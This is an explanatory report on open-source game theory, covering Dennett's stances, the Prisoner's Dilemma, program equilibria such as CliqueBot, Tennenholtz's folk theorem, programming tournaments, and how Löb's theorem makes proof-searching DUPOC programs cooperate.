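# Predicting other agents from their source code instead of their goals

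## Goals, mechanisms and games played by programs

An agent that has to act alongside another usually needs some idea of what the other will do. It can consider what the other agent wants and believes, and assume that it acts sensibly on both. People routinely predict each other this way, and game theory uses the same approach. An agent can also examine the procedure that produces the other's actions by reading it, running it, or proving facts about it. This method is of little use between people, who can't read each other's decision procedures. But a computer program is a text that another program can take as input before choosing an action.

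Open-source game theory studies how programs behave when they can read each other's code. Its central finding is that such programs can cooperate in one-off encounters where the usual theory, which predicts agents' behavior from their goals, predicts no cooperation.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the standard terms for this distinction in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considered a person who plays chess against a computer and tries to guess its next move. The person can use any of three strategies, which Dennett called stances.

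A player who takes the physical stance predicts the chess computer from its exact physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the computer prints a reply. The calculation does not depend on what the computer is for or whether it works properly, so the player can also use this stance to predict breakdowns, such as an unplugged or flooded computer failing to answer. The method would work in principle for an intact chess computer, but in practice there would be too many variables for anyone to handle.

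The design stance ignores the machine's physical makeup and starts from its intended function. Dennett counts the program as part of the design, the "impermanent part" of it. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions by hand and work out the computer's reply to any move. The description can be coarse or fine, from modules that generate strategies down to individual transistors and switches. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the simpler example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This kind of prediction assumes that every part does its job. If the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, that assumption would fail and the predictor would have to fall back on physics.

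A good chess program, however, is too complicated to follow by hand. Dennett thought this was already true of the best machines of 1971, even for their designers. The player must instead take the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational agent. The player works out what the computer ought to want and what information it ought to have, then looks for the move that best serves those wants given that information, and expects the computer to make it. In chess the wants are checkmate, winning pieces and a sound defence. The information includes the position on the board, and possibly also the opponent's habits, such as a weakness for trading knights against bishops.

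The intentional stance takes no knowledge of circuits or code. But it assumes more than the design stance, because the machine must function as its designers intended and also have a nearly optimal design. The predictor must also be able to find the best move, which is hard when the machine is the better player. The choice between stances is practical. The same person can take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance requires only that ascribing beliefs to the machine yields good predictions, not that the machine "really" has them.

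Predicting a program from its source code has the characteristics of Dennett's design stance. Source code abstracts from hardware. The same text can run on different machines, it contains nothing about voltages, and a prediction drawn from it fails if the machine breaks down. People sometimes call reading source code a physical-stance approach, which by Dennett's definitions is wrong, or at least misleading. The label makes some sense if one contrasts only two of the three stances, as technical work on agency tends to do. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which asks when a physical system may count as an agent, contrasts the intentional stance with the physical one and explicitly leaves out the design stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise models how the intentional stance relates to the physical.

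*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, that changes in steps under one rule. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on keeps its state, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, yet cells can in principle be arranged to form a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a machine would need about 10 trillion cells, which would be about three kilometres across on a screen with millimetre-sized cells.

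An observer can predict this object in three ways. The first is to apply the rule to every cell. The second is to ignore the cells and follow the Turing machine's symbols and states, which Dennett calls a "higher design stance". Source code belongs to this level of description. The third is to ignore the machine too and work out White's best move.

In the rest of this report, goal-based modelling means predicting an agent by attributing goals and beliefs to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. This approach is also called the intentional stance. Program-based modelling means predicting an agent by reading, running or reasoning about the procedure that produces its actions.

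### What goal-based modelling gains and where it fails

The simplest argument for goal-based modelling is that it takes so little computation. In the Game of Life example, a predictor that doesn't consider White's best move has to compute the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The saving is at least as large in the real world. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, though nobody can do so by tracing photons to the retina and neurotransmitters to the muscles.

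Predicting an agent from its goals takes little effort, but it usually gives a short list of likely actions rather than a single answer. A typical chess position allows many legal moves. Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the opponent will very probably choose one of those. Similarly, we cannot predict a stock trader's exact trades from their goals, though we may have good grounds for confidence that they will not buy utilities today.

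Dennett's other, more ambitious argument is that goal-based descriptions capture something that even perfectly accurate lower-level descriptions miss. He is answering an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict human beings by physics alone. If the Martians don't need beliefs and desires to predict us, perhaps beliefs and desires exist only from the point of view of less intelligent observers. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a pattern despite predicting the event correctly.

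The argument persuasively shows that tracing a mechanism through one case tells the predictor little about which changes to the mechanism would have made no difference. It does not show that goal-based predictions are more accurate, and in the story they are not. Program-based modelling has the same limitation as tracing a mechanism. Two programs can differ in every line and still behave alike, and a predictor that compares only the lines will miss this.

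A pattern can also be useful without being perfect. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett counts a pattern as real if it permits a shorter description of the data than an item-by-item list, and then imagines two gamblers betting on the same noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes far fewer errors but has to do much more calculation for each bet. Both make money, and the better method depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation each gambler can do. The choice between predicting an agent from its goals and predicting it from its program depends on the same two things. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, extends the point to whole sciences. A slime mould that finds the shortest route through a maze is a set of feedback loops to a control theorist and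 a goal-directed creature to a developmental biologist, because researchers in each field compress the behaviour in the way that suits their own predictions.

The known weakness of goal-based modelling is its assumption that agents are rational. A predictor who knows that a mouse sees a cat on the left and cheese on the right will expect it to go right, but only by assuming that the mouse draws the obvious conclusion from what it sees. If the mouse draws such conclusions about cats but not about traps, the predictor can add an exception. According to Dennett, each further exception makes the predictions more cumbersome and less certain, until the predictor gives up the assumption of rationality and in effect predicts from the mouse's design. In milder cases, such as a person who deceives himself or holds contradictory beliefs, the method gives no clear answer about what the person believes,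 and Dennett thinks there may be no fact of the matter.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's pragmatic test for beliefs, but reports that attributing beliefs to language models can be significantly harder than attributing them to people or animals. Changing the surrounding text easily changes what a model appears to believe, and the model can treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

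A further limit, which matters more for games, is that a goal-based prediction contains no information about the agent's mechanism, and its success doesn't confirm any particular account of that mechanism. Dennett's example is the prediction that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians will answer "thirty-five" when asked for seven times five. The prediction would hold equally well for Martian mathematicians, whatever they had inside their heads. A goal-based model must therefore give the same forecast for any two agents with the same goals, information and options, even if their programs differ.

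### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Dennett calls game theory "inescapably Intentional", but does not mean this as a criticism. The theory describes what rational players would do, and Dennett thinks it fits human beings as well as it does because evolution made them competent players. In its most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, goal-based reasoning leads to the most frustrating result.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, here Alice and Bob, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without first seeing the other's choice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the traditional payoffs. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

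| | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice: D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The exact numbers do not matter as long as their order stays the same: a lone defector does best, then a mutual cooperator, then a mutual defector, and a lone cooperator does worst. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a realistic instance. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Suppose neither cares about the other's streets. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their streets, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. So each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does,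 but if both do so, both end up worse off than if both had given to the climate.

Suppose Bob predicts what Alice will do from her goals. Alice wants as many points as she can get. If Bob cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, so Bob predicts that she will defect. Alice reasons about Bob the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

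A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best response whether the other player cooperates or defects, which makes it a dominant choice. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

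Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that a player can give the best response in this game without knowing anything about the opponent. Predicting Bob's action more accurately would not help Alice, since she would defect whatever he did. Knowledge of the other player would have to change the result in some other way.

### Submitting programs instead of actions

The other way is to change what the players choose. In a program game, Alice and Bob each submit a computer program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs C or D for its player. The players then receive payoffs from the same table as before.

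From the 1980s onwards, several authors independently proposed games played by programs that can read each other's code. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer to carry out and a file that the computer can read and compare with other files. Program games use both roles, whereas ordinary game theory uses only the first.

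Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give a recent formal definition of games played by programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Each player submits a program from a fixed set of admissible programs, and run(*p*, *q*) is the action that program *p* takes when it receives the code of *q*. If Alice submits *p* and Bob submits *q*, Alice's action is run(*p*, *q*) and Bob's is run(*q*, *p*), and the payoff table determines their payoffs from these actions. Every admissible program must halt with an action on every admissible input, since otherwise some pairs would have no outcome. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning a pair (*p*, *q*) where neither player can get a higher payoff by switching to another admissible program while the other player's program stays the same. The definition extends to any number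 of players.

The simplest programs make no use of their input. Andrew Critch's post *osgt is weird* starts with CooperateBot, whose code is two lines long:

```
def CB(opp):
    return C
```

Here "opp" stands for the opponent's source code, which CooperateBot ignores. A program that does look at its input can apply any test whatever to it. Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on program games for years, described a deliberately silly one to Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: cooperate if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a", and otherwise defect. In the notation above one could write it like this (the computer counts characters from zero, so number 4 is the fifth):

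```
def abot(opp):
    if opp[4] == "a":
        return C
    return D
```

Suppose Bob submits this program. Alice's result now depends on how she spells hers. Bob's program defects against CooperateBot because the fifth character of CooperateBot's code is "C". It cooperates with a program she names "abot", whose code has an "a" in that position. Alice could also submit a program that always defects and name it either "DB" or "adb".

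| Alice's program | Alice's action | Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (always cooperates) | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| DB (always defects) | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| abot | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| adb (always defects) | D | C | 5 | 0 |

Bob's action varies across the four rows although his program stays the same, which is what makes program games worth studying. The argument for defection relied on comparing 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, holding Bob's action fixed each time. In a program game, Alice can hold only Bob's program fixed. When she swaps one program for another, Bob's program receives a different input and may do something else, so she may be choosing between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that a player's choice can affect what the opponent does. This influence runs through an ordinary input to an ordinary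 computation.

The table also shows that influence is not enough for cooperation. Alice's best reply to "abot" is "adb", which exploits it. Bob would then do better to submit a program that always defects, so "abot" belongs to no program equilibrium. The test fails because the fifth character of a program does not affect what the program does. A test can support cooperation only if Alice cannot pass it while defecting. The earliest solution, a program now known as CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of its own text, and two copies of it form an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate.

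Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. If both programs always defect, neither player gains by submitting a different one, because the other player's program ignores its input. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomises is also a program equilibrium, with each player submitting a program that plays their equilibrium action regardless of input. Source access, meaning access to the other agent's complete program as an input to one's own decision, therefore adds possibilities to the game without removing any.

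Program equilibrium still relies on goal-based modelling, but applies it to the programs' designers. The programs may read each other's code without modelling anyone's goals, but we expect those programs because their designers, Alice and Bob, want points and choose accordingly. Conitzer and Oesterheld regard this as both a convenience and a gap. Taking the designers' point of view avoids the circularity that arises when two agents each try to predict the other's prediction, and it lets ordinary game theory apply. However, it leaves open how an agent that has another agent's code should reason.

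Duclaux and colleagues count model weights, company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, along with software. Access to a program also varies. The fullest access is to the program's text, which a reader can compare with other programs, analyse or prove theorems about. An agent with a running copy can feed it inputs and watch what it does, possibly including in the situation the two are about to face. The weights of a neural network, the numbers set by training, determine its behaviour as completely as code does, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast their opacity with code that people and machines can inspect and test. A program can still take weights as input. *Parametric Open Source Games*, by Todorov, t Napel and Müller, defines a class of games in which each player chooses a list of parameters and its behaviour may depend on the opponent's list. Black-box access allows only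 queries and a view of the outputs. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities grade access in a similar way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places a grey-box level, with a limited view of a model's internal states, between black-box and full white-box access. An agent may also know much less, for instance only that its opponent comes from the same company or the same family of models.

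## Comparing the text of two programs

The simplest thing a program can do with its opponent's source code is compare it with its own. CliqueBot does just that:

```
def CliqueBot(opp):
    if opp == my_source:
        return C
    return D
```

`my_source` stands for CliqueBot's own full text, and the `if` line compares the two programs' texts character by character. CliqueBot cooperates if they match and defects otherwise, whatever the other program would have done.

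Suppose Alice submits CliqueBot. Bob then has these options:

| Bob's program | Bob's action | Alice's action | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | C | C | 3 |
| Any other text that defects | D | D | 1 |
| Any other text that cooperates | C | D | 0 |

Bob's best choice is to submit CliqueBot too, which earns him 3, since any other program earns him at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The lone defector's payoff of 5 does not appear in the table because Alice's program cooperates only with a copy of itself, and that copy also cooperates.

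Comparing the whole text gives CliqueBot a protection that the test for an "a" in fifth place lacked. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the difference with an idea from evolutionary biology. A gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them generous to anyone else with a green beard. A mutant that grows the beard without the generosity can then exploit the rest. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because its label is its entire source code, so any program that copies the label also copies the cooperation.

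A program that compares its opponent's text with its own can't contain a pasted copy of itself, because the copy would make the program longer and would have to include itself. The designers of a game can give each program its own text, and Tennenholtz built an expression for this, MY PROGRAM, into the programming language of his paper. Howard showed that a program can make the comparison without being given its text. His algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the remainder is that passage again in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard printed a working 37-line version in BASIC.

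### A program with several inventors

Howard learned just before the article went to print that R. P. McAfee had already found the self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the history of games between programs from McAfee and Howard, through a section of a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, to Tennenholtz's 2004 paper. The name CliqueBot comes from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014).

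In 1966, Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players in identical positions must reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and tried to make sense of it by replacing the vague idea of similar reasoners with identical programs. Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of the self-recognising program and five programs that always defect, each playing every other once. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a defector scores 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A self-recogniser scores 2 points against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

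Howard argued that a program could compare only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the two programs could differ in all other respects. This was his answer to the objection that two copies of one program are really a single player and so face no genuine dilemma. One could even write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. I find his reply convincing for the game itself, since each player's payoff still depends on a separate action. It is less relevant to Rapoport's argument, because CliqueBot follows a fixed rule and doesn't reason about what a rational player would do.

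Tennenholtz presented the pair of programs as an equilibrium and then generalised the result to every finite game. In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved related results for commitment devices, which bind a player to an action that depends on what the other players have committed to.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result that any feasible payoffs can be reached in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it can guarantee itself. The classic versions concern repeated games, where players can punish a defection in later rounds, but Tennenholtz's version applies to a game played once.

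It relies on two definitions. A set of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if the players can reach it on average by each choosing an action, or randomising between actions, independently of the others. Player *i*'s threat point *v*ᵢ is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold *i* when *i* responds as well as possible:

*v*ᵢ = min over *s*₋ᵢ of max over *a*ᵢ of *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ)

Here *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff, *a*ᵢ is *i*'s action, and *s*₋ᵢ lists the other players' strategies, which are independent and may be random. The theorem is that the payoffs reachable in program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give every player *i* at least *v*ᵢ.

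To prove that every such payoff is reachable, Tennenholtz writes one program for all the players to submit. It contains each player's strategy for producing the target payoffs and, for each player *i*, the strategies with which the others can hold *i* down to *v*ᵢ. The program compares every other player's text with its own. If all the texts match, it plays its player's strategy for the target payoffs. If player *i*'s text differs, it plays its player's strategy for holding *i* down to *v*ᵢ. If only player *i* submits a different text, *i* therefore gets at most *v*ᵢ, which is no more than *i*'s target payoff.

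Conversely, no equilibrium can give player *i* less than *v*ᵢ. Programs in Tennenholtz's language can test only whether texts are the same, and *i* can always submit a text that differs from everyone else's. The other programs play the same strategies whichever such text *i* submits, so *i* can submit one that plays the best action against those strategies and earns at least *v*ᵢ.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how unequal the results can be. Each player's threat point is 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a text under which Alice always cooperates, Bob cooperates half the time, and either defects if the other's text differs. Alice gets 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5. Bob gets 3 half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 4. To defect every time, Bob would need a different program, but Alice's program would then defect, leaving him with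 at most 1. Alice would also get at most 1 by switching, so she has no reason to switch either. The agreed text could even have Bob cooperate as little as a third of the time, giving Alice an average of exactly 1 and Bob about 4.33.

The theorem thus allows cooperation without favouring it over the many other equilibria, including mutual defection. It also requires the players to randomise independently, so two people who want to meet but prefer different places cannot use this construction to toss a shared coin and always end up together. Finally, an equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who deviates alone. LaVictoire and colleagues cite later work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on equilibria that also withstand groups of players who deviate together.

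### How an extra space ends cooperation

Suppose Bob has the same idea as Alice but phrases it in reverse:

```
def CliqueBot(opp):
    if opp != my_source:
        return D
    return C
```

Each program would cooperate with a copy of itself, but the two defect against each other, and Alice and Bob get 1 each. Oesterheld gave this example to Filan and added that a single extra space would also make the programs defect. Howard noticed in 1988 that extra spaces in one line of the BASIC program would split a population into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against the rest. LaVictoire and colleagues compare the result to a war between cliques. The versions written by the program's inventors would also have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee in the notation of recursion theory.

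In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch leaves the players no worse off than in the ordinary game, where both would defect. Tennenholtz's general construction is riskier, because a stray space triggers the punishment, and in some games mutual punishment leaves both players worse off than ordinary play would.

The players can avoid these problems by agreeing on a text beforehand. Oesterheld thinks this is sometimes realistic, since one player can show the other a program and propose that both submit it. Agreeing is much harder when people write their programs independently, at different times, and for more complicated tasks than a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

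A program could also include a list of acceptable texts, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers would still have to anticipate each other's programs. Removing spaces and standardising variable names before the comparison would help with trivial differences. No such clean-up can identify every pair of programs that behave alike, because no algorithm can decide this for all pairs.

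### What people submitted to tournaments

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran an open tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in which programmers could not rely on a shared text. Each entrant submitted one function in the language Scheme, which received an opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, but none played against itself. Entrants could describe their programs to each other but could not copy code. Under these rules, CliqueBot would never have met an identical program, so it would have defected in every game.

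According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won the 21-entry tournament with 39 points, and the top three programs all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Luck had a large effect on the scores. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Sy's program fell to third on average. Quinn's entry, which had defected against everything except those three cooperators in the original run, came first, and selbram's, which had defected in every game of that run, came second.

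At least one entrant searched its opponent's code for strings. It looked for "quine", "eval" and "thread", and finished last in both the original tournament and the reruns. Oesterheld recalls that many entries used tests of this kind, and that the winner contained the right words but defected anyway. The published results do not support his memory of the winner.

In a 2014 LessWrong tournament, programs played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and could run their opponents before each move. Eleven programs took part, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first. Both used simulation to work out whether an opponent would punish defection. According to their published descriptions, none of the eleven compared program texts.

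String searches were more common in a later contest on the prediction market site Manifold. The rules in Manifold's *Which &lt;=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* limited each program to 240 characters of JavaScript. A program received its own code, its opponent's code and identification number, and the history of their match, which lasted between 1 and 100 games. Entrants could submit up to three programs, at most one of them in private. One public entry consisted of this line:

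```
r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;
```

The variable `c` holds the opponent's code, and setting `r` to 1 means cooperating. The program therefore cooperates with any opponent whose code contains the characters "r = 1", presumably because a program that always cooperates can consist of just that instruction. A later entry began with the same characters:

```
r = 1; r = (d === 2) ? 1 : ((d < 14) ? 0 : h.every((r) => r.o))
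```

The opening instruction has no effect, because the next one overwrites it. The rest of the line cooperates with opponent number 2, defects against every other opponent numbered below 14, and cooperates with those numbered 14 or above until they defect. The string-searching program, which was number 9, found "r = 1" and cooperated, but the other program defected against it in every game, like Howard's mutant with a green beard.

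Of 62 submissions, 42 remained after disqualifications for errors and rule violations. The string-searcher scored 55 points. Two other public entries that judged opponents by their text, one by its length and one by whether it contained "Math", scored 50 and 48. Filan, who also took part, thinks simple text tests can be better than nothing when a program has little room for analysis, but all three programs scored below one that always defected without analyzing its opponent, which scored 57.

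The winning program, by a user called Multicore, scored 85 points, one more than each program would have earned if all had always cooperated. Before each move, it ran its opponent's code to test whether the opponent would cooperate on that move and whether it would retaliate after being exploited. If the opponent did both in these tests, Multicore's program copied the opponent's previous move, or cooperated if there was none. Otherwise it defected. Programs with hard-coded responses to particular opponents took the next three places. Some entrants had written programs that cooperated only with a chosen favourite, but Multicore calculated that removing the points these programs gave their favourites would not have changed the order of the top five.

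### Responding to behaviour

Researchers have concluded that a program should respond to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent is written. According to Cooper and colleagues, one advantage of programs that run their opponents is that they respond identically to any two opponents that behave identically.

Filan pointed out that treating programs alike when they behave alike on every input would not be enough to make CliqueBot and the version with the reversed rule cooperate. Given CliqueBot's text as input, one cooperates and the other defects. A more useful test is what the opponent will do in the present encounter. Oesterheld agrees that robustness still lacks a settled definition, and he told Filan that it is an intuitive notion in his own paper, *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It is also unclear how much deviation a robust program should forgive, for instance from an opponent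 that cooperates 95% of the time.

A program can try to prove what its opponent will do, as DUPOC does, or run the opponent and copy its action, as εGroundedFairBot usually does. In both cases, the opponent may be trying to predict the program in turn. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it only compares two texts, and that comparison always finishes.

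## Proving what the other program will do

CliqueBot defects against every program whose text differs from its own, including programs that would have cooperated. A program can look past such differences by trying to prove what its opponent will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study two programs of this kind. DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it:

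```
def DUPOC_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(DUPOC_k) == C"):
        return C
    return D
```

CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", has the opposite default:

```
def CUPOD_k(opp):
    if proof_search(k, "opp(CUPOD_k) == D"):
        return D
    return C
```

`proof_search` goes through every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and passes each one to a proof checker, which accepts only a valid formal proof of the statement in quotation marks. Since *k* is finite, the search always ends. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. Arithmetic can describe an opponent written in any programming language, because a number can encode the program's text and running the program is then a calculation with numbers.

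The limit on proof length, *k*, can change the result. Suppose CUPOD meets DefectBot, which always defects. If *k* is 10, CUPOD cooperates and gets 0, because no formal proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. If *k* is a billion, enough for a proof of about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects. Similarly, DUPOC defects against CooperateBot until *k* is large enough for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

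No opponent can exploit DUPOC, whatever the limit. DUPOC cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate, so DUPOC is never the lone cooperator. Likewise, CUPOD never exploits anyone, because it defects only against opponents that defect against it. CUPOD seems the friendlier of the two, so one might expect it to cooperate more easily with its own copies.

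### Two copies of DUPOC

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit DUPOC with the same very large *k*. Alice's program cooperates only if it finds a proof that Bob's program cooperates. Bob's program is the same program facing the same opponent, so each program cooperates only if it first proves that it will cooperate itself.

Critch and colleagues put this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would find nothing and the programs would defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including himself, all got it wrong at first. Some guessed cooperation, but for the invalid reason that both programs would be better off.

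Most people who guess that the programs will defect are thinking of an infinite regress. A proof that Alice's program cooperates would apparently have to show that it finds a proof that Bob's program finds a proof that Alice's program finds a proof, and so on forever, so it could not fit into *k* characters.

This reasoning wrongly assumes that a proof about a program must retrace everything the program does. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program works on every list without running it on any. Likewise, anyone who reads DUPOC's code can prove, without carrying out its search, that if a proof of cooperation exists within the limit, DUPOC will find it and cooperate. This establishes only a conditional statement, but a theorem of logic turns it into a proof that the programs do cooperate.

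### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that φ has a proof in Peano Arithmetic. Löb's theorem is then:

> If Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then", so the premise is that Peano Arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true". Löb's theorem implies that Peano Arithmetic can prove this only for sentences it can prove anyway, even though it sounds like something it should be able to prove about any sentence.

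For example, let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 does not equal 1, "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1, and hence that it is consistent. If Peano Arithmetic could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

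Let φ be "both copies of DUPOC cooperate", and ignore the length limit for the moment. It follows from the code that if φ has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate. Peano Arithmetic proves this implication, written □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem it also proves φ, so the programs find that proof and cooperate.

Critch and colleagues outline the reasoning behind the theorem in four steps, which in this case go as follows.

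1. Write a sentence Ψ: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs will cooperate." A sentence of arithmetic can refer to itself by a trick much like the one that let Howard's program recognise its own text.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof step by step yields a further proof, namely that Ψ has a proof. Ψ itself is the claim that if it has a proof, both programs cooperate. Together, the two proofs make a proof that both programs cooperate.
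3. The programs are searching for a proof of cooperation, and they cooperate if there is one. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly the claim that Ψ makes, so Ψ is true.
4. The first three steps are a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ now has a proof, and Ψ is true, both programs cooperate.

The argument uses only the fact that the programs would cooperate if they had a proof. It does not assume that they cooperate.

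The real DUPOC stops at *k* characters, so it isn't enough for a proof to exist. It must also be short. Critch proved a bounded version of the theorem for this purpose. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, and write □[*n*] φ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters". Let *f* be a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The bounded theorem is:

> If the proof system proves that □[*f*(*k*)] *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some number, then it also proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above some threshold.

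For DUPOC, *p*(*k*) is "DUPOC with limit *k* cooperates with its copy", and *f*(*k*) is simply *k*.

The theorem supplies one general proof, of fixed length, that covers every *k* above the threshold. Applying it to a particular *k* adds a few lines that contain the number *k*. The logarithm enters because the number of digits in *k* is roughly its logarithm. If the general proof ran to a million characters, the version for *k* = 2,000,000 would be only slightly longer, since that number has seven digits. Once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit and both programs find it.

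So two copies of DUPOC with a large enough *k* cooperate, and each player gets 3. They also form a program equilibrium, because Bob could get more than 3 only by defecting while Alice's program cooperates, and Alice's program never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Critch imagines the two programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time, so that neither answer affects the other. Even then, Bob's program can't gain by defecting at the last moment while Alice's prints C, because a program that prints D in this situation isn't DUPOC. Alice's program would have read that program's code instead, found no proof that it cooperates, and defected.

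### Two copies of CUPOD

The same theorem leads two copies of CUPOD to defect. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "CUPOD with limit *k* defects against its copy". If *p*(*k*) has a proof within the limit, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes the statement true. The bounded theorem then guarantees a short enough proof for every sufficiently large *k*, so both programs find one and defect. CUPOD therefore scores 1 point against its copy even though it cooperates by default, while DUPOC, which defects by default, scores 3 against its own copy.

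A longer search makes the result worse for two copies of CUPOD. When *k* is too small for either program to find a proof, two copies of CUPOD cooperate by default and two copies of DUPOC defect. When *k* is large, the CUPOD copies defect and the DUPOC copies cooperate.

Before the search begins, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. Under the theorem, the outcome is whichever one the programs try to prove. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, a forum post from January 2024, concludes that a designer can't build a neutral prediction module first and add preferences afterwards. When several predictions would each come true if the module made them, the designer has to specify which one to look for.

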